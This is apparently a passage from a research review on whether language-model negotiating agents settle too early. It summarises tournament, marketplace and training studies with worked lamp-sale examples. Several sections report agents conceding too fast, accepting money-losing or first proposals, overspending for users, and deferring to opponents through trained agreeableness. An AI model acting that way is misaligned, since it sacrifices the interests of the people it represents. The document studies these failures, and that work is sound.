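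Both language models, which date from 2024, tended to offer many chips for few, sometimes as many as five for one. Their proposals would have brought them little gain, and often a loss, and the other models in the group usually accepted them. People tended to offer about as many chips as they asked for. The programs asked for more than they offered, and the other programs often refused.

These habits hardly affect the group totals. In the three-colour version, GPT-4o groups captured 62% of the largest possible gain and human groups 59%. This isn't surprising when everyone in a group is equally generous, because a generous offer mostly moves money from the proposer to the accepter. The proposer would lose out if the others were less generous, but the experiment never mixed models with people or programs. Gemini groups captured 42–45% across the versions of the game, and the programs 74–80%.

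Qian and colleagues also checked whether a better trade came along after each profitable one. They call it "forced regret" when the player could no longer take the better trade because of what it had already given away. In one game, a player gained $1.80 on the first turn by swapping nine red chips for nine blue ones. On the next turn it couldn't take an offer worth $2.00, because that required ten red chips and it had one left. The researchers report high rates of forced regret for the language models.

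Forced regret resembles accepting too soon, but the measure relies on hindsight, since the player couldn't have known that $2.00 was coming. The Bayesian programs accepted every offer that gave them a gain and still earned the most. Accepting readily also costs less here than in the lamp example, because all nine turns take place even if the player trades early. The language models probably earned less because of the trades they proposed rather than the trades they accepted.

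### Going along with the first proposal

Yao, Zou and Hawkins (2026), in *Talk is Cheap, Communication is Hard*, measured acceptance more directly. In their game, two agents share a limited supply of resources. Each has private projects that turn specific resources into points, for example 50 points for three wood and two stone. The agents can send up to five messages each, and then both submit an order without seeing the other's. If the combined orders exceed the supply of any resource, neither agent scores in that round. A game lasts four rounds. The researchers ran 720 games with Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5 mini and Qwen 3.5 Flash, in every pairing and at three levels of conflict between the agents' goals.

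In 12.9% of rounds, one agent told the other what to take, usually in the first message. Yao and colleagues measure "first-proposal deference" by how closely the other agent's order matches that proposal. Claude Sonnet 4.5 accepted 44% of such proposals, Qwen 3.5 Flash 32% and GPT-5 mini 21%. The researchers interpret this as satisficing, taking an option that is good enough instead of looking for the best one. People do this too, because it saves effort and avoids friction. Satisficing differs from completion bias because an agent that saves effort need not value the finished deal, but both lead to the same choice in this game.

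Yao and colleagues conclude that the shortcut leads to a worse joint result more often than not. Their figures support this only for games in which the projects changed every round. In those games, 20.9% of proposals were followed exactly and led to a worse joint result, while 14.4% were followed exactly and led to the best one. When the projects stayed the same, the figures were 15.5% and 16.9%. In the first round of those games, before either agent had seen any results, they were 8.2% and 12.2%. So about 60% of the proposals that agents followed exactly in that first round led to the best joint result, compared with about 52% of all rounds in the study. Accepting the first proposal may have been a reasonable choice, at least for the pair, but the measure doesn't show whether the agent that accepted did worse than its partner.

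The study also gives reason not to treat unused messages as a measure of loss. GPT-5 mini and Qwen often submitted their orders before using all five messages. Claude Sonnet 4.5 used all five more often, but it also went along with the first proposal more often than any other model. When each model played against itself, GPT-5 mini did better than Sonnet at every level of conflict. In the most competitive games, it reached the best joint result in 38.4% of rounds, compared with 27.5% for Sonnet.

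To check whether the agents did badly because they didn't know each other's projects, Yao and colleagues showed both sets of projects to GPT-5 mini and Qwen before they talked. The pair's joint score rose from 79.6% to 85.3% of the maximum, but the share of rounds with the best joint result didn't improve. When a round ended with a workable but inferior plan, the agents repeated the plan unchanged 46.7% of the time, up from 23.1%. They seem to have settled on an early plan and kept it. This fits completion bias better than it fits ignorance, but it also fits caution, because a new plan might exceed the supply and leave both agents with nothing.

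The researchers also had a language model label the transcripts. It labeled about a third of all rounds as ones where agents avoided or narrowed the negotiation. This was especially common when a pair had changed an earlier plan but still fell short of the best result. This is a correlation, and the labels agreed only moderately with human readers' labels, but it suggests that more discussion would have helped in some rounds.

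### Readiness to agree, and the deals that follow

The results from Zhang and colleagues showed that a high agreement rate isn't evidence of early settlement. Agreeing more readily than people do isn't evidence of it either. *Talking terms* (Kirshner, Pan and Wu, *Decision Sciences*, 2025) reports that language models were more inclined to agree than people when suppliers and retailers negotiated a wholesale price and an order quantity. The researchers compared the models' outcomes with those of an earlier experiment on people.

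In *AI exhibits human-like bargaining behavior*, a magazine article about the same research, Kirshner, Pan and colleagues (2026) describe eight groups of three suppliers and three retailers, with costs that changed at random between negotiations. They attribute the models' behaviour to a short-sighted view that "any agreement is better than no agreement". That is true of a profitable deal when the only alternative is failed talks, but it leaves out the continuation value when rounds remain.

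The models' readiness to agree also had a benefit. Each model supplier and retailer together earned more of the available profit than the human pairs did, presumably because fewer profitable deals fell through, though they may have split it less equally. Perhaps the people held out too long, rather than the models giving in too soon.

A pair can also agree on terms when other terms would be better for both sides. An agreement is Pareto optimal if no other agreement would make one side better off without making the other worse off. When two sides bargain only over price, every price in the bargaining zone is Pareto optimal, because one side's gain is the other's loss. When they bargain over more issues, they can reach agreements that aren't. Suppose that fast delivery of the lamp would cost the workshop $2 and is worth $10 to the customer. A sale at $55 with slow delivery isn't Pareto optimal,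 because a sale at $60 with fast delivery would leave the workshop $3 better off and the customer $5 better off.

Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Mind or Message?*, tested this with job offers and supply contracts. Each negotiation covers five issues with five settings each, which makes 3,125 possible packages. Each side has a private table of how many points each setting is worth to it. On one issue, both sides want the same setting and only need to discover that they agree. Models from two families, which the paper doesn't name, negotiated in 160 pairs.

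The pairs reached agreement 96.2% of the time, after 5.94 turns on average. Only 0.7% of the deals were Pareto optimal, and the average deal lost 20.5% of the joint value available. In 76.6% of deals, the two sides missed the setting they both wanted. The average loss was similar whether the models were allowed to mislead the other side (21.6%) or told to be honest (19.5%).

Li and colleagues compare these results with those expected from picking at random among the packages both sides would accept. A random pick loses 24.1% of the joint value on average, so the models did only a little better. It is Pareto optimal 1.1% of the time and includes the setting both sides want 24.8% of the time, and the models' results were not clearly different on either measure.

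Two agents that took the first package above their reservation values might do about this well, so the results are compatible with early settlement, but they are equally compatible with the models misunderstanding the other side. When the researchers asked about the other side afterwards, the models named its top priority correctly 51.2% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. Their estimates of its reservation value were off by 22.9 points on average. They also tended to assume that the other side shared their priorities. When a model read a finished transcript, it identified a negotiator's top priority 66.6% of the time if its own point table matched that negotiator's, and 51.6% if its own priorities were the opposite.

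Understanding the other side better didn't help much, though. The half of the pairs that understood each other more accurately lost 20.0% of the joint value, and the other half lost 21.3%. Another cause, such as stopping too soon, may therefore have contributed. Almost every deal had an alternative that would have helped one side without hurting the other, so the pairs could have gained from talking further. But the paper doesn't state a limit on turns or test whether these models would have found the better package, so it is evidence only that the deals were poor.

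### The same games in 2024 and 2025

Experiments on NegotiationArena, an early platform for such work, showed that a model can get a bad price for several reasons other than completion bias. In *How Well Can LLMs Negotiate?*, Bianchi, Chia and colleagues (2024) ran three games on the platform with models such as GPT-4 and Claude 2.1. The games of trading resources and dividing a sum of money allowed up to eight rounds, and the game of selling an object allowed up to ten.

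In the sales game, the object cost the seller 40 units and the buyer would pay up to 60. Most pairs of models settled below the midpoint of 50, and GPT-4 as a buyer paid only 41 on average. In 20% of its sales games, GPT-3.5 misunderstood its goal as selling for exactly 40, its own cost. The models also had trouble understanding that accepting a trade ends the game. An agent that expects to keep bargaining after it accepts has little reason to refuse.

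GPT-4 tended to split the difference, proposing a price about halfway between the last two offers. This habit could hurt it when the buyer valued the object far above the seller's cost. Bianchi and colleagues tested a buyer whose valuation was about ten times that cost. In 41% of games, this buyer answered the seller's opening price with a higher one, compared with 11% for an ordinary buyer. Accepting at once would have been better in those games, so more bargaining doesn't always improve the result.

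Another result is evidence against a strong pull to close deals, at least in GPT-4. The researchers had it decide whether to accept a share of ten units, where refusing would leave both sides with nothing. In the standard two-turn game, it accepted almost any share above zero. When they added a turn before the same final decision, it accepted smaller shares less often. An agent that valued a deal for its own sake should have accepted small shares in both games. GPT-4 may instead have learned the right answer to a famous game and failed to apply it to a slightly different one.

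*The Illusion of Rationality* (Ríos, Manrique et al., 2025) repeated the three games with six models, most of them newer. Each model played the sales game 120 times in each role. Gemini 2.5 Pro tended to earn more than its opponents as both buyer and seller, while Claude 4.5 Sonnet did well as a seller and badly as a buyer. GPT-4.1 mini did badly in both roles. Settling early against every opponent could explain this, but so could poor negotiating skill. In the game of dividing 100 units, Gemini 2.5 Pro kept an average of 83 as the proposer against GPT-4.1 mini, which could have refused and made counteroffers.

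Ríos and colleagues also found that the opening price predicted the final price, with a correlation of 0.78 for Claude 4.5 Sonnet and 0.91 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, and that the two prices were close. Bianchi and colleagues had found a correlation of 0.716 for GPT-4. Buyers may have accepted the opening price, or something near it, without much resistance.

However, the newer correlations partly result from how the researchers calculated them. They expressed both prices as a fraction of the way from the seller's limit to the buyer's, and those limits changed from game to game. Suppose a seller always opens at 50 and always closes at 45. With limits of 20 and 60, the two fractions are 0.75 and 0.625. With limits of 40 and 80, they are 0.25 and 0.125. The fractions rise and fall together even though neither price has changed. Opening prices did bunch at round numbers, especially 50, so the correlations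 probably overstate the influence of the first price. The paper also gives no figures for the number of turns, so it doesn't show whether a buyer that paid close to the opening price accepted quickly or gave in slowly.

Researchers could answer the question for NegotiationArena's games by blocking an acceptance and comparing the payoffs, because it saves each game in a form that they can reload, change and run again.

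| Study | Round budget | Rounds used | Agreement rate | Value lost | What it shows | Did continuing pay? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liang and Xu | | 2.98 (equilibrium: 1.25) | 98.9% | 4.6% of possible surplus, plus 21–34% through delay | Late settlement on average | Not shown |
| Shah and colleagues, free text | | 5.0–6.2 (people: 5.6) | | Sellers kept 0–35% of the surplus at median prices (people: 50%) | Poor deals for sellers, probably fast concession | Not shown |
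| Qian and colleagues, three colours | 9 turns | 9 (fixed) | | GPT-4o 38%, people 41% of possible gain | Excessive concession | Only in hindsight |
| Yao and colleagues | 5 messages each per round | Often fewer than 5 for GPT-5 mini and Qwen | | 2–43% of joint value, by pair and level of conflict | Ready acceptance of first proposals | Not shown |
| Kirshner and colleagues | | | | | Readier agreement than people | |
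| Li and colleagues | | 5.94 | 96.2% | 20.5% of joint value | Poor deals | Not shown |
| Bianchi and colleagues | 8 or 10 | | | Sellers kept about 5% of the surplus against GPT-4 | Poor deals, poorly judged concessions | Not shown |
| Ríos and colleagues | | | | | Poor deals for some models | Not shown |

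## What early settlement costs in competitive bargaining

An agent that settles early can cost its owner money in two ways. It may give the other side a larger share of the gain (a transfer), or it may stop before the two sides find terms that increase the total gain (a loss of joint value). Both can happen in one deal. Suppose fast delivery of the lamp costs the workshop $2 and is worth $10 to the customer. The workshop's agent accepts $55 with slow delivery in round 2, when more negotiation would have led to $70 with fast delivery.

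| Deal | Workshop gains | Customer gains | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| $55, slow delivery | $15 | $45 | $60 |
| $70, fast delivery | $28 | $40 | $68 |

The workshop loses $13 by stopping early. The customer gets $5 of that, and neither side gets the other $8. Joint losses like this also occur in the job-offer and supply negotiations that Li and colleagues studied, where the average deal lost a fifth of the joint value. When price is the only issue, everything one side loses by accepting too soon goes to the other.

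Refusing an offer can also reduce the two sides' combined gain, because talks sometimes fail. In the original lamp example, where one refusal in five ended without a sale, refusing $55 raised the workshop's average gain from $15 to $24 but cut the customer's from $45 to $24, so the total fell from $60 to $48. A researcher who scores agents by their combined gain would therefore prefer the agent that accepts, even though the workshop's owner would prefer the one that refuses.

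### Why a soft agent looks fine against itself

Developers often test a negotiating agent against a copy of itself, which can hide the transfer completely. Suppose an agent accepts any offer within its limit and opens at $85 when it represents the workshop and $55 when it represents the customer. If a coin toss decides who opens, two copies will settle at $85 half the time and $55 the other half. The average price is $70, the middle of the bargaining zone, and each side gains $30 on average.

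Suppose the customer switches to a harder agent that also opens at $55 but always refuses the other side's opening price. When the workshop's agent opens at $85, the harder agent refuses and offers $55, which the workshop's agent accepts. When the harder agent opens, the workshop's agent accepts $55. The price is now $55 every time, and the workshop's average gain has halved to $15, even though its own agent behaves as before.

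In the tournament that Bergemann and colleagues ran, DeepSeek-V3 kept 51.5% of the surplus as a seller when the buyer was a copy of itself, but 38.2% when the buyer was OpenAI's o3. A developer who tested it only against itself would have missed this drop. The comparison doesn't show that DeepSeek accepted too soon against o3, since it may have conceded too much before the final offer.

### Five models in a round-robin

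In the tournament, each of five models released in 2025 played both buyer and seller against every model, including itself. Each of the 25 buyer-seller pairings bargained over the same 600 Craigslist and Amazon listings, 400 of which had a bargaining zone. The table shows each model's results on those 400 listings, averaged over all five opponents.

| Model | Surplus share as buyer | Deal rate as buyer | Surplus share as seller | Deal rate as seller |
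|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 47.2% | 98.0% | 77.0% | 95.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 44.9% | 96.7% | 72.6% | 91.7% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 35.1% | about 94% | 49.6% | about 92% |
| GPT-4.1 | 34.1% | 94.0% | 57.7% | 95.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 24.3% | 86.4% | 57.6% | 94.9% |

In both roles, o3 had the highest surplus share and the highest deal rate. As a seller, it opened at 3.04 times its cost on average, while the other four models opened at about twice theirs. When Bergemann and colleagues trained smaller models, however, demanding more did mean closing fewer deals.

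As a seller, o3 conceded faster than any other model, giving up 55% of the remaining distance to its cost in each round, although Bergemann and colleagues describe its concessions as calibrated. In the lamp example, o3 would open at about $122 and come down to $77 after one concession. Gemini 2.5 Pro gave up only 43% a round as a seller. If it opened at $80, twice the cost, it would be at $63 after one concession. A high opening leaves room for a large concession, so a concession rate is hard to interpret without the opening price.

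Gemini 2.5 Flash had the opposite profile as a buyer, giving up 67% of the remaining distance to its limit each round, compared with 47% for o3. If the customer's agent opened at $45 and conceded at Flash's rate, it would offer $82 after one round and $94 after two. At o3's rate, it would offer $71 and then $85. Flash conceded this quickly even though the instructions advised every model to open ambitiously and pace its concessions. It did worst when o3 was the seller, keeping 11.6% of the surplus. Sellers post the first price and usually do better, so the fair comparison is the 32.3% that o3 kept when buying from its own copy, rather than 50%.

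It is hard to say how much of Flash's loss came from accepting too soon. Its negotiations as a buyer lasted 5.72 rounds on average, less than one round shorter than o3's 6.50, and the averages include negotiations that ended because someone quit. Flash's fast concessions probably caused more of the loss, because it had already given away most of the surplus by the time it accepted a price.

Flash's deal rate also fits poorly with the completion-bias hypothesis. A buyer that wanted to close deals for their own sake should rarely miss one, yet Flash missed 13.6% of feasible deals, nearly seven times o3's rate. Bergemann and colleagues associate this with a cautious style that leads to more walk-aways. An agent that wanted the task over, with or without a deal, might also concede quickly and quit early. Flash should then have done badly as a seller too, but it kept about as much as GPT-4.1 and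 closed 94.9% of its deals. Perhaps the seller's advantage of naming the first price made up for this tendency.

As a buyer, Flash also kept a larger share of the surplus when its limit was higher. It kept 17% when its limit was in the lowest fifth and 30% when it was in the highest, whereas o3 kept 44–50% across the whole range. Bergemann and colleagues think that wide bargaining zones protect weak bargainers from their mistakes. If they are right, a test that used only expensive goods would understate how much an accommodating agent gives away.

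A hard opponent also led some models to make errors that they didn't make against softer ones. In the 200 listings with no bargaining zone, GPT-4.1 sold below its cost in 11.5% of its negotiations with o3, and Flash did so in 9.5%. Neither sold at a loss to any of the other four buyers, including a copy of itself, so their averages over all five opponents were only 2.3% and 1.9%.

These results come from only five models and don't isolate the effect of strategy, because the models differ in many ways besides how they open and concede. For example, o3 was built to reason at length before it acts. Having Flash open with o3's prices, and changing nothing else, would show how much of the gap comes from the opening.

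### The price of a high match rate

In the freight tournament that de Avila-Armenta and colleagues ran, agents on the same side also compete with each other. Every carrier negotiates with every shipper simultaneously, and a matching procedure then gives each carrier at most one shipper, so a carrier can agree on a price and still lose the job to a cheaper rival.

The table shows how the nine programs did as carriers in three markets: one with nine programs on each side, one with only seven carriers, and one with only seven shippers. The margin is the agreed price minus the route's reference price, averaged over all days, counting days without a partner as $0.

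| Program | Method | Balanced market | Few carriers | Few shippers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ML2 | imitation, with learned acceptance | $99 (79% matched) | $112 (84%) | $65 (62%) |
| RL | reinforcement learning | $90 (62%) | $142 (84%) | $41 (16%) |
| OPT2 | optimisation with a forecast of offers | $84 (80%) | $114 (91%) | $64 (69%) |
| OPT | optimisation | $80 (79%) | $79 (87%) | $75 (76%) |
| IS | search | $71 (69%) | $115 (82%) | $31 (23%) |
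| ML | imitation | $46 (89%) | $61 (94%) | $60 (86%) |
| RL2 | reinforcement learning among rivals | $29 (92%) | $36 (93%) | $36 (92%) |
| RV | rules with a continuation value | −$22 (92%) | $0 (93%) | −$40 (89%) |
| R | rules | −$46 (93%) | −$19 (93%) | −$62 (94%) |

In the balanced market, the four programs with the highest match rates earned the four lowest margins. R, whose threshold falls steeply towards its floor, found a partner on 93% of days and averaged $46 below the reference price. The top four programs are statistically tied, so their order means little.

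Comparing ML with ML2 is the closest thing here to a direct measurement of the acceptance rule's effect, because both use the same learned model to make offers and differ only in how they accept them. ML accepts when its estimate of the value of continuing is low enough, while ML2 uses a separate model that learned when a stronger program accepted. In the balanced market, switching from ML's rule to ML2's cut the match rate from 89% to 79% and more than doubled the margin, from $46 to $99. The 95% confidence intervals don't overlap, so ML was very probably accepting offers it should have refused.

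The advantage depended on the market, though. When shippers were scarce, ML2 earned $65 and ML $60, a difference well within the margin of error. A carrier that refuses an offer in that market may lose the shipper to a rival, which lowers its continuation value. RL was trained to bargain with one opponent at a time, so it never lost an agreed deal to a competitor during training. RL earned more than any other program when carriers were scarce, but when shippers were scarce, its match rate fell to 16% and its margin to less than half of what it earned in the balanced market. It still earned far more than R, because the few jobs it won paid about $250 above the reference price.

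R's rule also cost it little as a shipper. In the balanced market it earned an average profit of $1,094 a day, the second highest of the nine programs, and the top eight did not differ significantly. A shipper can choose the cheapest of several agreed prices, so competition between carriers probably limits how much it loses by accepting readily. The exception was RL2, which opened at about 94% of the most it was allowed to pay. It earned $788, at least $250 less than any other shipper, even though its match rate of 81% looked normal.

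Language models did badly in this setting as well. De Avila-Armenta and colleagues compared each of their nine older models with OPT2 and ML2 in both roles, and the models lost significantly in 32 of the 36 comparisons and won none. As shippers, the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 and R both found a partner every day, but Llama earned $549 and R earned $1,163. The 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3 earned $1,264, which wasn't significantly more than R earned. The market was synthetic, each model had a single prompt, and the researchers work for a company that develops freight negotiation software.

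### Real goods and people who didn't notice

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) tested bargaining over actual belongings rather than simulated prices. Anthropic, the company that develops Claude, recruited 69 of its own employees in San Francisco and gave each a budget of $100. Claude interviewed them about what they wanted to sell and buy, and at what prices. Agents then posted listings, haggled and closed deals in the office's messaging system without consulting anyone. In the one market whose deals were real, the agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000, and the employees brought in the goods and exchanged them.

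Anthropic ran four versions of the market at once. In two, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's strongest model. In the other two, each participant had an even chance of being represented by Claude Haiku 4.5, its smallest. Participants didn't know that the models differed. Only one of the four markets, an all-Opus one, led to real exchanges.

For the same item, an Opus seller got $2.68 more than a Haiku seller (p = 0.030), and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less than a Haiku buyer (p = 0.015). Each gap was about an eighth of the average price of $20.05. The same buyer paid $38 for a broken folding bike when Haiku sold it and $65 when Opus did. Anthropic also reports that Opus sellers got an average of $24.18 from Haiku buyers and $18.63 from Opus buyers. One would expect this difference if Haiku buyers bargain less hard, but the two averages cover different goods, so the $2.45 gap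 is a better estimate of what a weaker buyer loses.

These price gaps are transfers between colleagues. Opus users also completed about two more deals each than Haiku users (p = 0.001), a large difference given that the average participant in the real market took part in 5.4. A missed deal can waste joint value, so people with weaker agents may have lost out through both worse prices and fewer deals.

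The people who got worse deals didn't seem to notice. A person sees the price their agent got, but not the price another agent would have got for the same thing. On a fairness scale from 1 to 7, where 4 meant fair to both parties, deals made by Opus averaged 4.05 and deals made by Haiku averaged 4.06. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred what Opus got them and 11 preferred what Haiku got them, a split that could easily arise by chance.

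The differences between models that Project Deal measured can arise well before anyone accepts an offer. For example, Opus asked $60 for a lab-grown ruby and several buyers bid it up to $65, while Haiku asked $40 for the same ruby and came down to $35. Most of that $30 difference was already present in the asking prices.

Opus could also be quick to accept. In one exchange that Anthropic published, an Opus agent buying a folding bike listed at about $75 offered $55. The seller's agent suggested splitting the difference at $65, and the Opus agent agreed at once. The price was well under the buyer's $100 limit, but the exchange doesn't show whether the seller would have taken $60.

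Telling the agents to bargain hard made little difference. Sellers who gave such instructions got about $6 more per item, but almost all of this came from setting asking prices about $26 higher on average. Buyers who gave such instructions paid no less. This was a small market among colleagues, and instructions that specify when to refuse an offer might have a different effect.

Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026) is a more controlled sequel in which the main loss was of the other kind. Employees in six offices each brought a book to give away, chatted with Claude for about five minutes about their taste in reading, and sent an agent to trade for a book they would enjoy. Each person also ranked ten books so that the researchers could check how well the agent predicted their preferences. The agent put two books in the same order as its owner 61% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

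According to Anthropic, the agents traded well, and the market fell short mostly because the agents knew too little about the people they represented. This is evidence that early settlement was not the main source of loss in this market. If an agent wrongly believes its owner would love a novel, it will do no better by bargaining longer for it. The researchers also reran the trading many times with other models and instructions, and again the choice of model affected negotiating outcomes more than the instructions did.

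### Taking the first seller, and paying too much

A shopper's agent can also settle too early by accepting an offer before looking at other sellers. In *Magentic Marketplace*, the Microsoft study that introduced the term "proposal bias", sellers gained 10 to 30 times as much from answering quickly as from offering better quality. If most shoppers' agents behave this way, sellers will have good reason to spend money on speed rather than on the product. Settling early then reduces the joint value of the deal as well as shifting some of it from shopper to seller. Suppose the first workshop to reply makes a lamp worth $100 to the shopper, and a slower one makes a lamp worth $120 at the same cost. Choosing the first loses $20 of joint value, whatever price the agent then negotiates.

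*The Automated but Risky Game* (2025), by Shenzhe Zhu, Jiao Sun and colleagues, studied consumer markets where both the buyer and the merchant use agents. Some agents got much better deals for their users than others did. Anthropic compares this result with its own. Zhu and colleagues also found that agents sometimes overspent or accepted unreasonable deals, at a cost to both consumers and merchants. A hard price limit in the software could stop an agent from overspending, but not from settling early.

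### What holding out can lose

*Advancing AI Negotiations*, by Michelle Vaccaro and colleagues (*PNAS*, 2026), provides the best evidence for a softer approach. It describes a competition in which entrants wrote prompts for negotiating agents, which played more than 180,000 negotiations against each other in several scenarios. Warm agents did better on all the main measures, including how often they reached a deal and how much value they got. Positive language, gratitude and questions were associated with reaching agreement. Dominant agents were especially good at claiming value, but ruthless ones lost deals to impasse.

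Longer conversations were also more likely to end in impasse, but this may be because two sides that are far apart talk for longer before failing, so it doesn't necessarily favour settling early. The finding about warmth is harder to explain away, but it is compatible with o3's success in the round-robin because a negotiator can be warm without conceding on price. The workshop's agent can thank the customer for an offer of $55, ask what matters most to them, and still counter at $75. Flash's problem as a buyer was that its offers moved too fast, and it could have slowed them down while staying polite.

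The competition shows that a high surplus share can be a poor guide to how well a negotiator does overall. When the workshop's agent insists on $70 but could have had $55, it earns more only if more than half of customers agree.

When delay costs money, a quick deal can be the better policy even if a better price is available. Suppose refusing $55 is worth $24 on average, $9 more than accepting it, but takes four more rounds. Accepting is then better if each round costs more than $2.25. A round could easily cost that much if staff must follow the talks or the lamp loses value before it is sold. For software bargaining over a durable good, a few more messages usually cost almost nothing.

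If the workshop's agent can deal with only one customer at a time and has a long queue, it should maximize its earnings per round. Accepting $55 in round 2 earns $15, or $7.50 a round. Bargaining until round 6 earns $24 on average, or $4 a round, so the agent should accept the earlier offer. But most software can run many negotiations at once. If lamps are scarce instead of the agent's time, each low-priced sale uses up a lamp that a later customer might have paid more for, so the agent should be slower to accept.

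A lasting relationship can also be worth more than a better price. Suppose a customer who gets the lamp for $55 has an 80% chance of returning after each purchase. That customer will make five visits on average, worth $15 each, or $75 in total. An agent that bargains harder and averages $24 a visit does better only if the customer's chance of returning stays above 68%. The workshop would have to measure that chance among its own customers, because an agent that sees one negotiation at a time can't see which customers return.

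## How post-training could produce the habit

Post-training could lead an agent to settle early in at least four ways. Human raters may favour agreeable answers. Nearly all the transcripts a model imitates may end in a deal. Training may reward the model for closing a deal but never for walking away. Training on other tasks may also teach the model to declare its work finished. A reward for closing or a general habit of finishing would give an agent a completion bias, but agreeableness and imitation could lead it to accept early without that bias.

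Most of the evidence on the causes of this behaviour, like the evidence on the behaviour itself, concerns deal rates, prices and rounds rather than agents accepting deals that lose them money.

### Raters who like agreement

Preference training can turn a mild preference among raters into a strong habit in a model. Suppose raters see two answers of equal quality and choose the more agreeable one 60% of the time, which is odds of 1.5 to 1. Preference training usually includes a penalty for drifting from the model's starting point. If the penalty has weight β, the policy that best balances it against the raters' preferences multiplies the original odds of the agreeable answer by 1.5^(1/β). With β at 0.1, even odds become about 58 to 1. Training usually moves the model toward that optimum but stops short of it.

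The best-known evidence that this happens is a 2023 study of sycophancy by Sharma and colleagues. According to Albayaydh and Zhao's *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* (2026), the study found sycophancy in preference-trained assistants from several model families and traced it partly to human preference data that favoured agreeable-sounding answers. Albayaydh and Zhao extend the argument to bargaining, arguing that a model trained to be agreeable has a structural incentive to concede too soon or to accept the other side's view of the situation, whether or not that is good strategy. They offer this as a possible explanation for premature concession, separate from poor reasoning.

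Their experiments don't test the explanation, because they compare ways of structuring a negotiation rather than stages of training. One result also suggests that models can differ a lot after broadly similar training. In a sealed-bid auction where the best strategy is to bid exactly what the item is worth to you, one model did so in all 30 trials and the other did in only one.

Bergemann and colleagues attribute agreeableness to pre-training rather than post-training. That is possible, but pre-training teaches a model to predict text, so it should make the model only as agreeable as the text itself.

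It's also unclear whether deference to a user carries over to an opponent. In an ordinary chat, the person typing is the one whose approval the model was trained to win. A negotiating agent deals with two parties: its owner, whose instructions usually come at the start in the system prompt, and the opponent, whose messages then arrive turn by turn, often where a chat user's messages would go. If the model has learned to please whoever is talking to it, the workshop's agent will defer to the customer. If it has learned to please whoever gives it instructions, the same training should make it bargain harder for the workshop.

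A tester could separate these explanations by keeping every offer the same and changing only how it arrives. The customer's offers would appear as user messages in half the games and as data returned by software in the other half. A lower acceptance threshold in the games with user messages would suggest that deference has carried over.

The evidence is mixed on whether models have a general tendency to defer. The effect of the counterpart's language in TERMS-Bench suggests that agents defer to an opponent. But in Shah and colleagues' house sale, GPT-4.1-mini gave in only as a seller, and a general tendency to defer should have made it give in as a buyer too. Both studies tested finished models, so neither can show which stage of training produced the behavior.

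If preference training is the cause, the acceptance threshold should fall only after that stage. It should fall further when the customer's agent sounds disappointed, and hardly at all when the counterpart is a program that sends only numbers. The workshop's agent should also believe false claims too readily, such as that similar lamps usually sell for $50. If the agent accepts $55 just as readily from a program that sends only numbers, the habit probably has another cause.

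### Transcripts that end in a deal

If a model is trained to imitate negotiations that nearly all ended in agreement, its training examples will show people accepting many kinds of offer and rarely walking away.

Chawla, Wu and colleagues (2023) argue in *Be Selfish, But Wisely* that a model trained to imitate the negotiations in DealOrNoDeal tends to agree however good or bad the deal is, because nearly 80% of those negotiations end in agreement. DealOrNoDeal is a widely used collection of 5,808 negotiations between people. Each pair divides some books, hats and balls, which are worth different amounts to each person. Someone who gets everything scores 10 points, and both score zero if they don't agree.

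In one example, the imitation model, Bob, values the only hat at 7 points, each of three balls at 1 and the two books at nothing. Bob offers the other side all the balls and one book, which would leave him with 7 points. The other side asks for the balls and the hat instead. Bob replies "deal" and scores zero. Walking away would also have scored zero, so he had nothing to lose by refusing. This is a very clear case of accepting too soon, but it's a single conversation, and the model was a small neural network of a kind that predates today's language models.

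Training against an agreeable partner can also have the opposite effect. Chawla and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train a second agent against the imitation model, rewarding it only for its own points. It learned to demand a lot and concede little because its partner usually gave in. When two copies of this agent met, they got stuck repeating their demands.

The researchers then had the selfish agent negotiate with about 100 people, and did the same with a fair version that also lost points for unequal outcomes. The selfish agent failed to agree in 19.8% of its conversations and the fair one in 5.2%. When they reached a deal, the selfish agent averaged 6.96 points and the fair one 6.32. Counting failures as zero, the averages were 5.58 and 5.99, a difference that wasn't statistically significant. So a corpus full of agreements can produce a model that accepts too readily, and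 that model can then produce one that holds out too long.

The 80% figure is also weaker evidence than it looks, because it doesn't show how people reached their agreements. Suppose every seller in a collection of transcripts refuses three offers and accepts the fourth. The agreement rate is 100%, but a model that imitates these sellers will learn to refuse three times. Better evidence would include which offers people accepted and what they would have got by refusing them. The conversations in DealOrNoDeal average 6.6 turns, so many participants bargained before they agreed.

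Bergemann and colleagues found that training models to imitate another model's bargaining made them more selective about deals in most cases. They had DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, bargain against itself, then trained two Qwen3 models, with 8 billion and 14 billion parameters, on the filtered transcripts. As a seller against GPT-4.1, the 14-billion-parameter model closed 97.3% of feasible deals before this training and 49.3% after it. The smaller model also closed fewer deals as a seller. It closed more as a buyer, probably because it had been so poor at the game that the training mainly taught it how to play.

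These results are evidence against the idea that imitation generally produces early settlement, but particular transcripts could still produce it. A direct test would be to train two copies of a model on transcripts with the same prices and lengths, one set with sensible walk-aways and the other with almost none. If the proportion of agreements matters in itself, the copy trained on almost no walk-aways should accept lower offers.

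### A reward that can't recognise a good refusal

After imitation, Bergemann and colleagues trained the same models by reinforcement learning. Each model bargained against GPT-4.1, as buyer or seller at random, and received the reward

R = 0.5 × parsing + 0.5 × execution + 0.5 × consistency + utility

The first two parts measure whether the model's commands were well formed and ran without errors. Consistency measures whether the model accepted a worse offer than one it had refused, and whether it proposed worse terms than the opponent had already turned down. Utility is the model's share of the surplus if it made a profitable deal, and zero if it made no deal or lost money on one.

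Suppose the workshop's agent in the lamp example makes no errors and passes both consistency checks, so that it starts with 1.5 points.

| What the workshop's agent does | Utility | Total reward |
|---|---|---|
| Sells at $70 to a customer who would pay $100 | 0.50 | 2.00 |
| Sells at $55 to the same customer | 0.25 | 1.75 |
| Walks away from that customer | 0 | 1.50 |
| Sells at $25 to a customer who would pay $30 | 0 | 1.50 |
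| Walks away from that customer | 0 | 1.50 |

In the last two rows, selling a $40 lamp for $25 earns the same reward as walking away, although the sale is a mistake and walking away is correct. Bergemann and colleagues identify this tie as a flaw and argue that, together with the chance of a positive reward from any profitable deal, it biased the training towards closing.

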